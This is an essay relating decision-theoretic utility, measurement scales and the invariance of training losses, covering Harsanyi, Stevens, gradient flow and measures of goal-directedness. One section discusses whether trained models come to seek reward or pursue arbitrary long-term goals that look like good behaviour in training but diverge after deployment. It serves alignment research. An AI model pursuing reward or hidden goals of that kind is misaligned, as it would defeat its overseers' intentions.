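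Even e^u can measure outcomes if we replace the expectation with a geometric mean weighted by probability. Tea, coffee and water then score 2.72, 2.23 and 1. To combine the scores, we raise each to the power of its probability and multiply, so the lottery gets 2.72^0.75 × 1^0.25, or 2.12, which is e^U. These scores represent the person's preferences as accurately as u does. The theorem shows that an expectation can represent the preferences, but u is unique up to an affine transformation only if we require an expectation.

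Economists took much of the 1950s to sort this out. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Paul Samuelson in 1950 and William Baumol in 1951 condemned expected utility because its cardinality seemed to undo Vilfredo Pareto's work in making utility ordinal. The early disputants had overlooked the difference between u, which is cardinal, and the utility of lotteries. Daniel Ellsberg helped clarify matters in 1954 with an article on "classic and current" notions of measurable utility. In a passage from *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* (1958), quoted on Econlib, Baumol set out to show that the von Neumann–Morgenstern index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense.

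### Is this utility a measure of well-being?

The same two levels underlie a long dispute in welfare economics. John Harsanyi considered one ranking of lotteries for society and one for each individual. He proved that if all of these rankings satisfy the axioms, and a lottery is better for society whenever it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, then the value of an outcome for society is a sum of the individuals' utilities, with each person's scale suitably chosen. He took this to justify utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being.

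Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi had added up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities without showing that they measure well-being. Suppose policy A gives two people utilities of 4 and 0, and policy B gives each of them 2.2. B has the higher total, 4.4 against 4. But if each person's well-being is the square of their utility, A produces 16 units of well-being and B produces 9.7. Harsanyi's formula would then rank B higher despite its lower total well-being, because it would be adding up square roots of well-being, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

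In a reply that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi called Sen's refusal to treat these utilities as welfare a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Many economists were readier to agree with Sen, but Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) observe that those who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse his critique without examining it further.

John Broome defended Harsanyi by arguing that a complete description of preferences over lotteries includes the operation of mixing lotteries as well as a ranking, and that this operation makes the theory cardinal. Weymark (2004), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, replies that the objection still applies when the mixing operation is included. In the published version, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had ignored a real feature of expected utility theory, which Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he still finds their proposal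 normatively unconvincing.

Greaves thinks the disagreement is largely about words. If one cubic parcel is "twice as big" as another, it might have twice the side length, face area or volume. Ordinary usage settles which parcel is bigger but not which of these measures is meant. She tentatively argues that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose a precise meaning and see what followed from it, although he should have said he was doing so.

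Both sides can accept the mathematics but disagree about whether the scale used to calculate expected utility is specially suited to measuring how well someone's life is going. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, derives a different cardinal measure of welfare from ordinal evidence and what he considers natural working hypotheses. With that measure, Harsanyi's theorem has different implications for social welfare. The ordinal evidence alone therefore does not determine a single cardinal scale.

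### From lotteries to losses

Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, developed in the 1950s, is the closest match to training. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that economists now regard it as the standard framework, and that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend well to it. In Savage's framework, a person chooses an act, and the outcome of that act depends on the state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for instance, has one outcome if it rains and another if it does not. The probability of rain is the same whichever act the person chooses.

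Parameter settings correspond to acts and examples to states. The model's performance on an example is the outcome, and the per-example loss measures how bad it is. The total loss weights each per-example loss by the example's share of the data, just as expected utility weights utilities by probabilities.

| Decision theory | Training | Transformations that keep the ranking of options |
|---|---|---|
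| Act or lottery | Parameter setting | – |
| State | Example | – |
| Probability of a state | Example's share of the data | – |
| Utility of an outcome | Per-example loss, with the sign reversed | Affine, given a rich enough set of options |
| Value of the whole act or lottery | Total loss, with the sign reversed | Any increasing function |

The two uniqueness rules are therefore compatible. After averaging, utility theorists can replace U with e^U and engineers can replace L with e^L without changing the ranking. Applying the exponential before averaging can change it. For the same reason, taking logarithms of success rates on separate prompts before averaging them could reverse the order of two models.

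Perplexity illustrates both levels. It is the geometric mean of 1/p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and it ranks models in the same order as L. Computing perplexity for each token and minimising the average would instead minimise the arithmetic mean of 1/p, which is a different objective. The same difference arose earlier between taking the geometric mean of e^u and taking its expectation.

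Utility theorists derive the expectation from axioms about preferences, while engineers write an average into the loss by choice. They could instead use the largest loss on any example, but that rule violates the independence axiom. Under it, a certain loss of 1 is better than a certain loss of 2. But if each is replaced by a loss of 3 with probability one half, the worst case is 3 either way and the two options tie. John Rawls defended a rule of this kind for choosing between social arrangements.

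Noise in training moves the total loss down a level. The Gibbs distribution, which describes Langevin dynamics in the long run, minimises

(average of L(θ) over the distribution) − T × (entropy of the distribution)

among all probability distributions over parameter settings. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Here the parameter settings are themselves the outcomes of a lottery, and L sits inside an expectation. This explains why only an affine transformation of L, with a matching change of temperature, leaves the long-run distribution unchanged.

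### A separate constant for each example

Training allows more freedom than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in one respect. Replacing each per-example loss ℓᵢ with ℓᵢ + bᵢ, where bᵢ may differ between examples, adds the average of the bᵢ to the total loss. That average does not depend on the parameters, so the gradient is unchanged.

Engineers use this freedom when the target is a probability distribution q instead of a single token. They can train on the cross-entropy or on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of q. That entropy is 0.69 nats for an even split between two tokens and 0.33 nats for a 90–10 split. The two objectives have different values on every such example, but gradient flow follows the same path at the same speed with either one.

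Adding a constant to the utility of one outcome changes preferences between lotteries, because the probability of that outcome differs between lotteries. Suppose a person can have coffee for certain or a lottery between tea and water. If tea's utility rises from 1 to 2 while coffee stays at 0.8 and water at 0, the chance of tea that makes the person indifferent falls from 80 to 40 per cent. A training example has the same share of the data at every parameter setting, so adding a constant to its loss doesn't change how the settings rank.

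The matching idea in economics is state-dependent utility, where an outcome's utility may depend on the state in which it occurs, as when an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Adding 5 to the utility of every outcome in the rain raises the expected utility of every act by 5 times the probability of rain, so the ranking of acts stays the same.

Multiplication is more restricted, because the factor must be the same in every state. Doubling utilities only in the rain has the same effect as doubling the relative weight of rain, so we cannot separate probabilities from state-dependent utilities by observing choices between acts. For example, a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 3 contribute as much to expected utility as a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 1.5. Likewise, including an example twice in a sum of losses has the same effect as doubling its loss, although the noise can differ when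 training uses random batches.

Reinforcement learning on prompts combines both structures. The prompts come from a fixed collection, so they correspond to states, and adding a constant to every reward for one prompt does not change the expected gradient. But the model's parameters determine how likely each answer is, so the answers to a given prompt are the outcomes of a lottery. Adding a constant to the reward for only one of those answers changes what the model learns.

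### When the options are too few

The uniqueness proof assumed that we could offer the person any lottery. Suppose instead that the only lottery available is an even chance of tea or water, and the person prefers coffee to it. Coffee's utility could then be anything between 0.5 and 1. With only two outcomes, any two utility functions that agree on the order are affine transformations of each other, which is why right-or-wrong losses allow such a wide choice of transformations.

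In training, the available options are the combinations of per-example losses that some parameter setting produces. Suppose first that the model can vary every per-example loss independently within some range, and that there are at least two examples. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be smooth functions with positive slope, one for each example, such that the sum of the fᵢ(ℓᵢ) ranks all these combinations as the sum of the ℓᵢ does. The two sums then have the same level sets, so their gradients with respect to the losses are parallel:

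f₁′(ℓ₁) = f₂′(ℓ₂) = … = fₙ′(ℓₙ)

If ℓ₁ changes while ℓ₂ is held fixed, the slope f₂′(ℓ₂) stays the same, so f₁′(ℓ₁) must stay the same too. Each slope is therefore constant, and all the slopes are equal. The only transformations left are aℓᵢ + bᵢ, with one common factor a and a separate constant bᵢ for each example.

A model with few parameters may not produce such a range. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its losses on two examples are (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². Their average is θ² + 1. Squaring each loss before averaging gives θ⁴ + 6θ² + 1, which increases with θ². Both objectives therefore rank all values of θ the same way and give the same gradient-flow paths, even though squaring is not affine and is applied before averaging.

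Large language models have billions of parameters but often train on trillions of tokens, so they cannot vary all their per-token losses independently. Curved transformations can still change their training paths. To keep the paths the same, a single f would have to reweight the examples at every parameter setting without changing the direction of the total gradient. With d parameters, this imposes d − 1 equations at each setting. In the small example, d is 1, so there are no equations to satisfy. A large model would need a special structure, such as a symmetry between examples, to satisfy them everywhere.

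### Comparisons and distances

Under the completeness axiom, a person can compare any two lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it might be more realistic to allow cases in which someone can neither choose between two options nor call them equally good. Gradient flow leaves many pairs of parameter settings unranked in this way, because its paths do not determine which of two settings is better when the settings lie deep in different valleys of the loss.

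Decision theorists often describe incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, and count one option as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. The losses that share L's paths form a set of this kind.

Paths also contain more information than a ranking because steepest descent depends on how we measure distance. Suppose that, for a given basket, an extra kilogram of flour raises utility by as much as an extra kilogram of sugar. If both are measured in kilograms, steepest ascent adds them in equal amounts. If sugar is measured in grams instead, its slope is a thousandth as large, so steepest ascent adds a thousandth of a gram of sugar for each kilogram of flour, even though the person's preferences are the same. Gradient flow therefore requires a choice of how to measure distance, while consumer theory does not, because it never uses the direction of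 steepest ascent.

### Lange's argument and the training clock

Economists also tried to derive cardinal utility without lotteries. Pareto had asked whether people can rank changes from one combination of goods to another. Moscati, in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, traces the idea of cardinal utility to the discussion that followed, which was most intense between 1934 and 1938. In 1934, Oskar Lange argued that if people can rank such changes as well as the combinations themselves, their utility is unique up to an affine transformation.

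This argument also needs a rich set of options. Scores of 10, 8 and 0 for tea, coffee and water rank the three improvements in the same order as scores of 10, 6 and 0, but neither set of scores is an affine transformation of the other. With a continuous range of drinks, one could find a drink halfway between water and tea, then others at the quarters, and so on until every score was fixed. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, aimed to give the idea a foundation as general and precise as von Neumann and Morgenstern's for lotteries.

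Samuelson objected in 1938 that utility differences have to add up consistently, and that there was no reason why anyone's preferences should obey such an arbitrary restriction. *Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) shows that the restriction is less arbitrary than it seems. An ordinal ranking already determines some comparisons of differences, those in which one difference contains the other. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B under every increasing transformation. These comparisons already satisfy the standard consistency conditions. The ranking leaves other comparisons open, such as whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, so cardinal utility also requires the assumption that all differences are comparable.

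For the *Wall Street Journal* models, for example, the improvement from unigram to trigram exceeds the improvement from unigram to bigram on every scale, but which of the two consecutive steps is larger depends on the scale. The step from unigram to bigram is larger in both cross-entropy and perplexity. Under the increasing transformation −e^(−2L), the step from bigram to trigram is about 1.5 times as large as the step from unigram to bigram.

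Lange's critics also doubted that anyone could observe a ranking of differences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern preferred to use lotteries for this reason. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory* takes the stricter view that actual choices show only that someone preferred one alternative to another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) credit Patrick Suppes with a middle position, in which utility represents differences in preference but is still empirically connected to choices.

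Training supplies the missing kind of observation, because the squared speed of gradient flow, integrated over time, equals the fall in the loss. This gives the sizes of the loss differences as well as their order, so three points on a path are enough to distinguish L from L². In the one-parameter valley, L = x²/2 falls 3 times as much between x = 1 and x = 0.5 as between x = 0.5 and the minimum. For L², the ratio is 15. As before, this requires a steady clock and a known measure of distance.

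Timing makes the total loss cardinal, whereas the uniqueness theorem concerns the utility of outcomes, and the two scales can differ. Suppose a model trained by gradient flow on perplexity passes through losses of 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69 nats. Timing the run would show that the first fall in perplexity is 13 times the second. Another method is to look for per-token losses whose average ranks the parameter settings correctly. If the settings are varied enough, this gives cross-entropy, and the ratio is 3.9. Both methods put the three points in the same order, as Harsanyi's and Sen's measures of welfare would, but they give different relative sizes for the two improvements.

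## What content a training objective has

In the *Wall Street Journal* example, the improvement from unigram to bigram is 3.9 times as large as the next improvement when measured in cross-entropy, and 13 times as large in perplexity. Whether either ratio is a fact about the training objective depends on what an objective is. It could be the class of losses with the same paths, the formula the designers wrote, whatever the training procedure responds to, or just the updates.

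### The objective as a class of losses

A similar dispute arose in psychology in the 1930s, when a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured and never agreed. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed sorting scales by the transformations that leave them as useful as before. Mineral hardness has an ordinal scale, since any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. Celsius temperature has an interval scale, which allows only affine changes. Length has a ratio scale, which allows the unit to change but not the zero.

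Stevens judged statistics in the same way. The item at the median of a list stays there under every increasing transformation, but an item at the mean generally does not. Suppose a team trains a model with two recipes, using three random seeds for each. Recipe A gives losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0 nats, and recipe B gives 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5. Recipe A has the lower mean loss, 2.37 against 2.40, but the higher mean perplexity, 11.9 against 11.1. Recipe A has the lower median on both scales.

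*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) turned this idea into a definition by calling a numerical statement meaningful if no admissible change of scale can alter whether it is true. By this test, a statement about the ratio of two temperatures is not meaningful, because the ratio differs between Fahrenheit and Celsius. A statement about the ratio of two rises in temperature is meaningful, because that ratio is the same on both scales.

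*Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes a summary by Roberts, who distinguishes assertions that make sense from those that are "just artifacts" of the scale in use, and likens meaningfulness to invariance in geometry. The definition left some disputes unsettled, and Narens devotes much of a book on meaningfulness to one of them, the measurement of subjective intensity, which has been controversial since experimental psychology began.

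Rizza (2025) describes the programme of Suppes and Zinnes as having two steps. One is to show that numbers can represent a structure, and the other is to find all the transformations between the scales that represent it. The results on gradient flow fit this pattern, since the loss L represents a family of paths and the converse result gives the other losses that represent the same family.

On this view, a statement is about the objective only if it is true of every loss in the class, so "this setting is a saddle" qualifies but "this improvement was twice that one" does not. The best argument for the view is that training on either of two losses in the class takes the model through the same states to the same end, so the difference between the losses explains nothing about the trained model.

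The main reply is that the numbers are useful even where the definition rules out using them. Stevens conceded that psychologists constantly average ordinal data, and gave the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. Loss values have also been useful. The laws that predict loss curves to within a fraction of a per cent describe cross-entropy, and they would look quite different for an arbitrary f(L).

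### The objective as the designers' formula

Stevens ended his paper with a practical test, which is to ask how far one can transform a scale and still have it serve all its previous functions. Engineers use a loss for more than computing gradients, so the test allows fewer transformations for their purposes than for gradient flow.

One such use is early stopping. The held-out loss L and the perplexity e^L reach their minimum at the same step. But many stopping rules also require a minimum improvement, such as 0.01 nats per thousand steps. At a loss of 3 nats, this equals an improvement of 0.2 in perplexity. At a loss of 2 nats, the same improvement in perplexity requires a drop of 0.027 nats, so a team that wrote its rule in perplexity would stop sooner.

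The order of two models' losses is enough to pick the better model, but deciding whether an improvement justifies twice the computing bill requires knowing its size. Averaging over seeds also requires a scale, as the two recipes showed.

The best argument for specifying an objective by the designers' formula is that objectives have to combine. A team that adds a penalty R to its loss gets a different minimum from L + R than from e^L + R, and adding a new dataset has the same effect. Someone who knew the formula, its data and its weights could therefore extend the objective, but knowing only the class would not be enough.

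Suppose two teams run identical code, but one plots cross-entropy and the other plots perplexity. It would be strange to say that their models had different training objectives because the graphs were labeled differently. If the teams use different stopping rules, their final models may differ, so the stopping rule belongs in the description of the training procedure. The loss formula records the designers' plan, including what they would do if the data changed, but some of its details may not affect the run in progress.

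### The objective relative to a procedure

Suppes and Zinnes remark that if the choice of Fahrenheit over Celsius were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish the two scales. They consider the idea of such an experiment absurd, and take this as evidence that the choice is arbitrary.

Such experiments exist for losses. At the same learning rate, gradient descent can converge on L and diverge on e^L, and a run with constant noise divides its time between two valleys in different proportions on the two losses. No such experiment can distinguish the two losses for a search method that only ranks candidates. This dependence on the method is the best argument that each combination of optimizer and noise has its own class of equivalent losses. That view also agrees with Stevens, who held that the type of a scale depends on the operations used to construct it.

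The objective would then change whenever engineers switched from SGD to Adam, but part of it would stay the same. If the loss rises all along a path from one parameter setting to another, the first setting is better under every transformation that any of these training procedures ignores. Engineers can also compare two optimizers by their final losses, which requires only ranking the losses. This answers the obvious objection that they could never test two optimizers on the same objective.

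Transforming the loss has the same effect on gradient descent as changing the learning-rate schedule, so observing the parameters cannot show which of the two the engineers did. Strictly, then, a training procedure determines a class of pairs of losses and schedules, and the loss alone has a definite scale only after someone has fixed the schedule.

### Nothing beyond the updates

Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" takes a more radical position on reinforcement learning with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. Turner argues that reward changes the network, whereas practitioners often treat it as a score for how good an outcome is. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computations led to that, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it, whether or not the robot has any concept of reward. Turner says much the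 same about loss.

de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle about the use of reinforcement learning to model natural agents. Reward has to be simple enough to provide update signals, and it also has to be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner accepts the first role and denies that the second comes with it.

The best argument for this position is that training updates need not come from a loss. The fine-tuning method DEFT follows a direction that is not the gradient of any function, and two networks with opposed losses can cycle forever without jointly reducing any single function. We can describe these cases without mentioning an objective, so perhaps we can describe all training that way.

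But "the updates" can mean either the changes that occurred in one run or the rule that gives the update at every possible parameter setting. The changes from one run are not enough, because we can't use them alone to predict what would have happened from another starting point. For gradient flow, the rule is the gradient field, which determines L up to a constant, so anyone who accepts the rule has accepted nearly all of the loss. The position is still right to deny that the loss expresses a wish of the algorithm or of the trained model.

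### What the trained model wants

Most of the replies to Turner are about the trained model. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Gwern argues in part that even a simple training algorithm can produce a network that plans ahead to obtain reward. In 2025 Turner conceded that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it for training to strengthen. He still predicted that training would not spontaneously turn a model into a reward-seeker.

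Neither side can settle the matter by analysing the loss. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists three hypotheses about what powerful AI systems will want: reward itself, a mixture of context-dependent habits, or some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several similar motivations plausible. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that motivations that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after deployment.

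Gradient flow on L and on e^L produces the same parameters if both run until they reach the same value of L. The resulting models therefore have the same goals, whatever those are, so the choice between L and e^L can't make a model more or less of a reward-seeker in this setting. This guarantee doesn't extend to transforming each prompt's loss before averaging, which can lead to a different model.

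### Can training pursue a goal that is not unique?

Training may be pursuing L even though it is just as accurate to say that it is pursuing L + 7 or e^L. Many different utility functions can likewise represent a person's preferences among tea, coffee and water, but the person still has preferences. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) even requires that a measure of goal-directedness stay the same when the utility function is shifted or rescaled.

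Training by gradient flow also allows curved transformations, and some people think this matters. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an online essay, one participant distinguishes optimization, which only moves a state up an ordering, from agency. An agent has to choose between gambles, such as a 30 per cent chance of one outcome and a 40 per cent chance of another, so it needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. On this view, gradient descent only follows the loss downhill. Another participant replies that gradient descent is a local form of utility optimization, and a third suggests that it counts as an agent over the parameters it adjusts.

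The distinction is useful, but it concerns how much a goal specifies. Someone who ranks holidays and never faces a risky choice still has a favourite. Noise also blurs the distinction, because the time noisy training spends in each valley depends on numerical differences in loss, even though the algorithm doesn't compare gambles.

A better objection starts from the two-valley landscape, where the same gradient-flow paths fit one loss whose lowest point is on the left and another whose lowest point is on the right. If the goal of training were to find the best setting, we should be able to tell from the paths which setting that is, and we cannot. I think this objection succeeds against the claim that the goal of gradient flow is to reach the global minimum. It does not refute the weaker claim that the goal is to lower the loss from wherever training starts, because that goal does not depend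 on which valley is deepest.

The other serious objection is that very different loss functions can fit the same training path, so a single run is no evidence that training was minimizing one of them rather than another. A single purchase is equally poor evidence of a shopper's preferences. In both cases, the remedy is to see what happens under other conditions.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives a criterion for when talk of goals is justified. If a coin always lands heads, we have no reason to say that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. Talk of goals becomes useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the detailed steps leading to it. Training often fits this description. Runs from different random seeds end with very different parameters, which nobody could have predicted individually, yet their final losses can be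 almost identical, as in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. The loss explains what the runs have in common, and any increasing transformation of it would explain this equally well.

### Reading a loss curve

If the objective is a class, many everyday remarks about training concern the scale on the graph. Suppose someone reports that the loss halved, from 6 nats to 3. Perplexity then fell by 95 per cent, from 403 to 20. If 1.7 nats of the loss are irreducible, the part that training could remove fell by 70 per cent, from 4.3 to 1.3. Subtracting the irreducible part changes no gradient, so on any view based only on training, we learn little about the objective from hearing that the loss halved. The cross-entropy did still halve, and the 3-nat drop means that the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) became 20 times as high.

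Saying that progress slowed requires less structure, but still more than an ordering of losses. If the loss is 6, 4 and 3 nats at three equally spaced times, it falls by 2 and then by 1, so progress slows. But the typical probability of the right token, e^(−L), rises from 0.2 per cent to 1.8 and then 5.0, so progress measured that way speeds up. The slowdown remains under every affine transformation of L. Whether progress slowed also depends on how time is measured, because training runs at different speeds on different losses in a gradient-flow class.

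The table holds the run and its clock fixed and shows which changes to the reported loss cannot affect whether a claim is true.

| Claim | Changes that cannot alter its truth |
|---|---|
| The loss fell between two checkpoints | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| Of two recipes with three seeds each, one has the lower median loss | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| One recipe has the lower mean loss | Affine transformations |
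| The loss fell less in the second hour than in the first | Affine transformations |
| The loss halved | Multiplication by a positive constant |

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if small language models lacked them and larger ones had them. Some of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly, but Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that much of the abruptness came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. Ranking models by p or by their chance of a perfect answer gives the same order, but as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a perfect answer jumps from 0.1 per cent to 2.8 and then 35.

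Defenders of emergence replied that people often need the whole answer to be right. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run. This is a fair reason to choose one scale for a particular purpose. Sudden improvement on that scale can matter to users without showing that the network changed suddenly.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted scores on various tasks against the models' training loss instead of their size. On some tasks, even with continuous metrics, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise. This kind of claim is much more robust, because the flat stretch stays flat and ends at the same model when either axis is relabelled by a strictly increasing function, though the threshold's value may change. The scales still affect how steeply the curve rises afterwards and, as Schaeffer and colleagues stressed, whether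 a rising stretch looks flat. For example, a success rate that rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent looks like zero on a small test.

### Measures that survive a transformation

Instead of checking claims one at a time, one can use measures of progress that ignore the unwanted transformations by construction. Yudkowsky's optimization power is the simplest. It requires an ordering of outcomes and a baseline that says how probable each outcome would be without any optimization. The power is

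−log₂(baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one)

Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. Any strictly increasing transformation of the loss leaves the number of bits unchanged.

In the valley L = (x² + 4y²)/2, the area inside a level set is proportional to its loss. If the baseline is uniform over settings with a loss of at most 2.5, a run from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.0625), where L is 0.133, scores 4.2 bits. Training on e^L gives the same score at that point. In a bowl with 1,000 parameters, each halving of the loss adds 500 bits, because the volume inside a level set shrinks much faster than the area does in the valley.

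The measure depends on the baseline. For one parameter x between −1 and 1 with a minimum at 0, reaching x = 0.5 takes 1 bit if the baseline is uniform in x and 3 bits if it is uniform in x³. The baseline has to be chosen, like the distance in gradient flow, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right one is most of the problem.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raises a different difficulty. If we know that any optimizer at work would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do so well only once in 1,024 tries. Bits measure how unlikely a result is by chance, but to infer its cause we also need to know how likely an optimizer would be to produce it.

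Ignoring the sizes of differences also has a drawback. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that coming second out of three should count for more when second place is nearly as good as first. It tries measuring each utility from the worst outcome, then calculating what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The resulting score doesn't change under affine transformations, but it does depend on irrelevant outcomes. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, reaching the best one scores 0.58 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that never happens raises the score to 1.58 bits.

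The essay also examines a proposal by John Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities proportional to 2^u. Each extra unit of utility then counts as one bit, so doubling the utilities doubles the measured optimization. Only adding a constant to every utility leaves the measure unchanged.

Progress is harder to define for a method that keeps a whole distribution of candidates, because the function it tries to increase changes at each step. Akimoto and Ollivier point out that such a method could move from distribution A to distribution B because B scores higher on the function defined at A, even though A scores higher on the function defined at B. An increase in the current function therefore doesn't establish progress by itself. The expected loss doesn't solve this problem, because an increasing transformation of the loss can turn a decrease in its average into an increase.

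They use a quantile for this reason. If a quantile of the loss goes down, it goes down under every strictly increasing transformation, although the size of the fall changes. Their proof also supplies a measure of progress with no loss values in it. When the best fraction q of draws get equal weight and there are no ties, the new distribution lands in the region that held the old best fraction with probability at least

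q × e^(K(1 − δ)/δ)

Here δ is the step size, at most 1, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old distribution from the new one. The result assumes very large samples. With q = 0.25, δ = 0.5 and K = 0.1, at least 27.6 per cent of new draws are good enough to fall in the old best quarter. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* also arrives at quantiles, but by a different argument. When states are only ordered, quantiles are the only way to summarise those along a trajectory, and the choice of quantile is one more free parameter.

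Both of these measures can describe training itself. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues, maximum entropy goal-directedness, describes how a system behaves, so it is better suited to the trained model. It measures how well the hypothesis that a system pursues a utility function U predicts what the system does. For a single decision, the hypothesis gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βU), where β represents competence. The score is the predictive accuracy at the β that best fits the actual behaviour, minus the accuracy of random guessing.

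In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best β is ln 2, which predicts the 80 per cent exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

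Doubling U halves the best β and doesn't change the prediction. A method that fixed β at 1 would instead rate the perfect mouse as more goal-directed towards 2U than towards U. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score is the same for U and aU + b whenever a is not zero. Because a can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

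Curved transformations change the score when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose a system picks options worth 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. It scores 0.143 for these utilities and 0.135 for their squares.

| Measure | Ignores | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power in bits | Any strictly increasing transformation | The baseline distribution |
| Whether a quantile of the loss fell | Any strictly increasing transformation | The choice of quantile and the distribution of candidates |
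| Wentworth's bits | Added constants | The unit of utility |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | aU + b with a positive or negative | The choice of decisions and outcomes, and the environment |

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the best policy for that goal fell, because the goal became easier to reach by accident. When they instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those.

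That search again faces the problem that many functions fit one path. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some function always rewards exactly what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little use in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. The utility function has to be defined over outcomes beyond the actions, and someone has to choose those outcomes. If the system pursues an outcome they left out, its score can be misleadingly low.
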